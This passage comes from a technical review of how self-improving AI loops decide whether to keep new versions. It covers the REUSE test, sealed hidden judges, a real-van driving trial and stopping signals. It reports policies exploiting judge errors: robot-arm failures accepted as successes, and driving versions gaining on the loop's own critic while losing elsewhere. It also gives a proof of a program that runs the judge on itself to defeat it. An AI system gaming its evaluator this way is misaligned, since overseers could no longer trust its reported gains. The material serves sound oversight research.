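REUSE does this by limiting the feedback the proposer receives. After each round, the proposer receives the loop's choice of candidate, if any, but no scores or failed tasks from the evaluation set. It can use a separate development set freely.

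Because of this restriction, the evaluation set can influence later proposals only through the list of past decisions. If that list is held fixed, the proposer's next candidates don't depend on the evaluation set, so an ordinary test of those candidates is valid. The number of possible lists is finite, so splitting the allowed error over all of them covers whichever list the run produces.

Suppose a loop tests K candidates per round and has kept p new versions before round t. It could have reached this point through C(t − 1, p) × K^p different histories, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the p rounds with a promotion. Each comparison gets an error allowance of

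δ = α × [1 / (t(t + 1))] × [1 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))] / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the error allowed for the whole run. The first two fractions spread α over the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions, and the extra factor of K covers the choice among the current candidates. Half of δ goes to a test that asks how often a fair coin would favour the candidate on at least this many of the disagreements. The other half goes to a lower limit on the size of the gain, and adding up these limits gives a guaranteed minimum for the loop's total progress.

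With n tasks, of which the two versions disagree on a share d, the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect is about

√(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

Take α = 0.05, eight candidates per round, and round 10 after two earlier promotions. There are 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories, and

δ = 0.05 × (1/110) × (1/12) / (36 × 512) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁹

so ln(2/δ) is about 20.7. With 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, the smallest detectable gain is √(2 × 0.1 × 20.7 / 2,000) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points.

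In that example, the versions disagree on about 200 tasks, and the candidate must win at least 143 of them. A single test at the 5% level would require only 113. The formula is also an approximation that assumes a large evaluation set. A candidate that is exactly 4.5 points better would pass about two-thirds of the time, and one that is a little over 5 points better would pass 95% of the time.

The requirement gets stricter as the run continues:

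| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2,304 | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 81 trillion | 7.2 points | 3.2 points |

Every promotion makes the next one harder, so REUSE works better for loops that make a few large improvements than for loops that make many small ones.

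Sun and colleagues tested it on a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen2.5 model proposed up to eight changes to the program, such as a different classifier or different settings. They ran each rule 30 times with each size of evaluation set, and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 held-out examples.

| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 tasks | Final gain, 2,000 tasks | False promotions, 10,000 tasks | Final gain, 10,000 tasks |
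|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of about 426 | 7.19 points |
| Population search ("Elite") | 89 of about 429 | 6.72 points | 59 of about 411 | 6.85 points |
| Paired test at 5% per candidate | 4 of about 192 | 6.45 points | 3 of about 243 | 7.23 points |
| 5% split equally over all 1,600 tests | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 points | 0 of about 195 | 6.90 points |
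| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 points | 0 of about 177 | 7.19 points |

REUSE cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero without lowering final performance. The paired test in the third row is a stand-in for PACE's betting test and uses a fixed number of tasks. It made few false promotions even though it has no guarantee for the whole run.

With 2,000 tasks, REUSE gained three times as much as the equal split. A looser test can't explain the difference, because by the formula above REUSE's test was stricter from round 7 onwards and immediately after any promotion. Better candidates may have reached REUSE's test, since the method allows a proposer to screen them on the development set first. The comparison used only one classification task, so it doesn't show how REUSE would perform on agents or language-model training.

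### Why stricter rules may not produce a better system

Hu and Tang's preregistered study compared stricter rules with greedy acceptance over whole runs, and no stricter rule reliably produced a better final system. With 16 selection questions, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (p = 0.06). Another rule, which chose a candidate on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half, ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be chance. A paired test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger.

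This doesn't conflict with the REUSE result, because REUSE didn't beat greedy acceptance either; their final gains were almost identical. The greedy loops' false promotions must have been mostly harmless, or they would have lowered the final score. REUSE does give developers stronger evidence that each change helped, which is valuable if changes are hard to undo or someone has to justify them.

The two studies also used very different amounts of evidence. With 16 questions, REUSE would require a first-round candidate to win on at least 11 and lose on none. By round 10, after two promotions, even winning on all 16 would not be enough. A strict rule on a tiny evaluation set rejects nearly everything, including the large first improvements that were common on TREC. Rejecting everything did no harm in ZayxShawn's runs where there was no real improvement to find.

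Greedy acceptance may also be stricter than it seems because of lock-in: when questions are reused, a current version that scored well on them by luck is harder to replace. If so, a further threshold protects against wrongly accepting a new version, an error that lock-in has already made rarer. Hu and Tang found that calibrated thresholds did improve single decisions on fresh questions, so the rules work under the conditions they assume. A developer with few evaluation tasks will probably benefit more from collecting additional tasks than from adopting a stricter rule.

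### Who supplies the evidence

All these rules assume the scores are accurate. If the judge overrates the new version, even a careful test will accept a false gain. Huang and colleagues therefore have a sealed judge, rather than the loop's own judge, decide whether to keep each new version. The sealed judge's data, parameters and schedule are hidden from the part of the loop that makes improvements.

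The sealed judge scores the old and new versions on the same conditions, one pair at a time, and updates a 95% interval for the average difference. Like PACE's wealth, the interval stays valid however often anyone checks it. The loop keeps the new version once the whole interval is above zero, and rolls back if the whole interval falls below zero or the evaluation budget runs out first. The loop receives only the decision to keep or roll back.

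Running both judges on every version makes it possible to measure the two sources of false gain described earlier:

reported gain − sealed gain = judge error + transfer gap

In the first round of one driving loop, the reported gain exceeded the sealed gain by 0.095 on a driving score from 0 to 1. Judge error on the loop's own data accounted for 0.070 of this, and the transfer gap between that data and the sealed conditions accounted for the other 0.025.

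In the robot-arm loops, the sealed conditions resembled the loop's own, so nearly all of the difference was judge error. In the failures that one classifier accepted (65 of 196), the gripper was still holding a can at the edge of the basket when the attempt ended, and the last camera frames looked almost the same as in a success. A copy of the classifier from before the loop made the same mistake on two such failures that the researchers examined, so the policy was exploiting an error that existed before the classifier was retrained.

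Larger judges didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, accepted only 3% of those 196 failures, but it rejected 31% of all successful attempts. Its keep-or-discard decisions matched the true result in 26 of 38 rounds, compared with 35 for the loop's own classifier.

| Loop | Who decides | Rounds | Versions kept | Worse versions kept | Confirmed gains discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
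| Robot arm | Sealed judge | 45 | 12 | – | – |
| Robot arm | Loop's classifier | 45 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot arm | True success on the loop's own test attempts | 45 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving | Sealed judge | 15 | 0 | – | – |
| Driving | Loop's learned critic | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For the robot arm, the sealed judge made fewer wrong decisions than the classifier, but the resulting policies were not clearly better. On new trials from the familiar starting positions, the final policies gained 18 percentage points on average with the sealed judge and 21 with the classifier. On new starting positions, they gained 6 points with the sealed judge and 2 with the classifier.

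The driving loops trained on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed judge tested them on recordings from Boston. In the runs that started from a published, fully trained driving model, the new versions scored 0.047 to 0.058 higher on the loop's own evaluation frames but 0.075 to 0.107 lower in Boston. An exact judge given only the loop's own frames would have kept 8 of these 15 losing versions, or all 15 if it had treated every frame as independent evidence instead of averaging over each drive.

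About 70% of this drop already appeared on unseen recordings from the three training cities. Huang and colleagues also tried training on the truly best of 20 proposed paths for every frame, so that the critic's errors couldn't affect the result. The new version still did worse in Boston at all three training speeds. A developer could therefore have detected most of the drop by setting aside whole drives from the training cities, but not by improving the critic.

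In another driving loop, the model learned from new recordings of human drivers and did improve. Its average score in Boston started at 0.638. The final scores depended on who had decided which versions to keep:

| Who decides | Final score in Boston |
|---|---|
| Loop's learned critic | 0.649 |
| Sealed judge | 0.674 |
| True scores on the loop's own frames | 0.689 |

The critic accepted only one of 11 large first improvements. Its results for the other ten were inconclusive, so the loop discarded them. The sealed judge accepted all 11, but its results for every later candidate were inconclusive. Those candidates gained at most 0.017, and a gain must be about 0.03 for the sealed test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The exact judge on the loop's own frames accepted many of these smaller gains and produced the best final policy.

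Relying on the same kind of evidence gave the best result in one loop but would have kept worse versions in another. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule using only the loop's own data can tell these cases apart, because the same results on that data are compatible with either a gain or a loss elsewhere.

On 76 pairs of driving policies where the true result was known, the sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of the 59 losses. An ordinary test, with the number of recorded drives fixed in advance at 50, accepted nearly as many gains with less than half as much data. The advantage of the sealed test is that a developer doesn't have to fix the amount of evaluation beforehand. However, the sealed test's guarantee assumes fresh conditions in each round, and the driving loop reused one pool from Boston. Each decision revealed a little about that pool, a leak that REUSE accounts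 for.

### The trial on a real van

Huang and colleagues also tested whether one published improvement, made in simulation, held up on a full-size electric van. The older version of the driving model had learned by imitating people, and further reinforcement learning raised its simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904.

The main route was 144 metres long with a left curve. The van drove it six times with each version, in back-to-back pairs and random order, at no more than 4 metres per second. The safety driver didn't know which version was driving. Each drive's score was the share of the route the van completed before the safety driver had to intervene.

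The newer version got further in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 metres compared with 41.2. If the versions were equally good, the newer one would win all six pairs only 1.6% of the time. But neither version completed the route, because the safety driver stopped all 12 drives in the first half of the curve, where both versions steered towards the inner kerb. Both completed a straight route every time, and the newer version went further in the single pair on a right curve.

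Six pairs were also too few to satisfy the study's acceptance rule. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −50% to +57% of the route, so a loop using that rule would have rolled back the new version. The trial supports the direction of one simulated gain, on one vehicle and mainly one curve. It didn't include a self-improvement loop on the van, and it can't show how well simulated gains carry over in general.

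### Losses beyond the time limit

Even a sealed judge with no errors can miss a decline if it scores each version over too short a period. In the proof from *The Self-Improvement Problem* described earlier, every new version gains a point on the time-limited score but loses a point of true performance, so a judge that measures that score perfectly accepts every new version.

The paper's remedy, occasionally re-evaluating with a larger budget, works only if that budget lets the slow answers finish. It also makes sense to compare the latest version with the first as well as the previous one, because losses too small to detect in a single round add up.

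A second proof concerns judges that assess behaviour without a time limit. A program can run the judge on itself, then do the task badly if the judge would accept it and well if the judge would reject it, so either decision is wrong. Therefore, no automatic judge that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Randomising the judge doesn't remove this limit, and hiding it only makes such a program harder to find. This worst-case result doesn't imply that practical judges often fail this way. A time limit blocks this method because the program can't finish running the judge before its own time runs out, but the slow decline in the first proof remains possible.

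### Signals for stopping

Rolling back discards one version, but a loop can keep proposing and rolling back indefinitely. Several signals suggest that further rounds aren't worthwhile.

| Signal | What it rests on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The audit score falls, as it does beyond the peak of the gold-score curve | True labels or an independent grader, on tasks the loop doesn't use | A small audit can't separate a peak from noise |
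| The loop's score rises while the audit stays flat | Both scores for the same versions | The audit may share the judge's errors |
| No candidate in a batch meets the required gain | A test that limits the chance of wrongly concluding this | A better proposer might still find an improvement |
| Many rounds in a row end undecided | A calculation of the smallest gain the test can detect | Small real gains may remain |
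| A longer evaluation shows a loss | A larger budget than the routine one | It misses losses beyond that budget too |

If a developer uses the audit to choose when to stop, the audit becomes part of the selection, so the developer needs to measure the final gain on a fresh set of tasks.

A rejected batch of candidates is weak evidence for stopping if the test had too little data. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that ends each round with one of three verdicts: a named candidate meets the required gain, none does, or the budget ran out before the answer was clear. The requirement can also include no loss on a set of control tasks. BranchCert limits the chance of error in the first two verdicts, and it reduces the number of runs by running the current version once per task for all the candidates.

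In six recorded loops in which a Qwen model rewrote its own prompt, the most efficient form of Wang and colleagues' BranchCert method reached a verdict in every round after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores, with no wrong verdicts. A run of "none better" verdicts is a good reason to change the proposer or stop. But BranchCert's guarantee covers only the tasks in the set, so it doesn't show whether an accepted change works on new tasks.

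Huang and colleagues tested whether signals that a loop could record without a sealed judge could predict a large gap between the two judges one round ahead. For the robot arm, the best of 48 signals was the total vertical movement that the policy commanded. In 81% of comparisons, it ranked a round with a large gap above a round without one, where guessing would give 50%. The best of 13 driving signals reached only 67%. Picking the best of many signals also makes these figures higher than they would be in a new loop, so such signals are more useful for deciding when to run an audit than for deciding when to stop.

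The loop's own best score is a particularly poor guide to which version to keep. When Huang and colleagues replayed the driving runs and returned each time to the version with the highest reported score, they kept eight new versions, each worse than the one it replaced. A cautious test on scores from the loop's own judge kept three worse versions. Every rule that used the sealed judge's scores, including one that used only 17 recorded drives, kept none.
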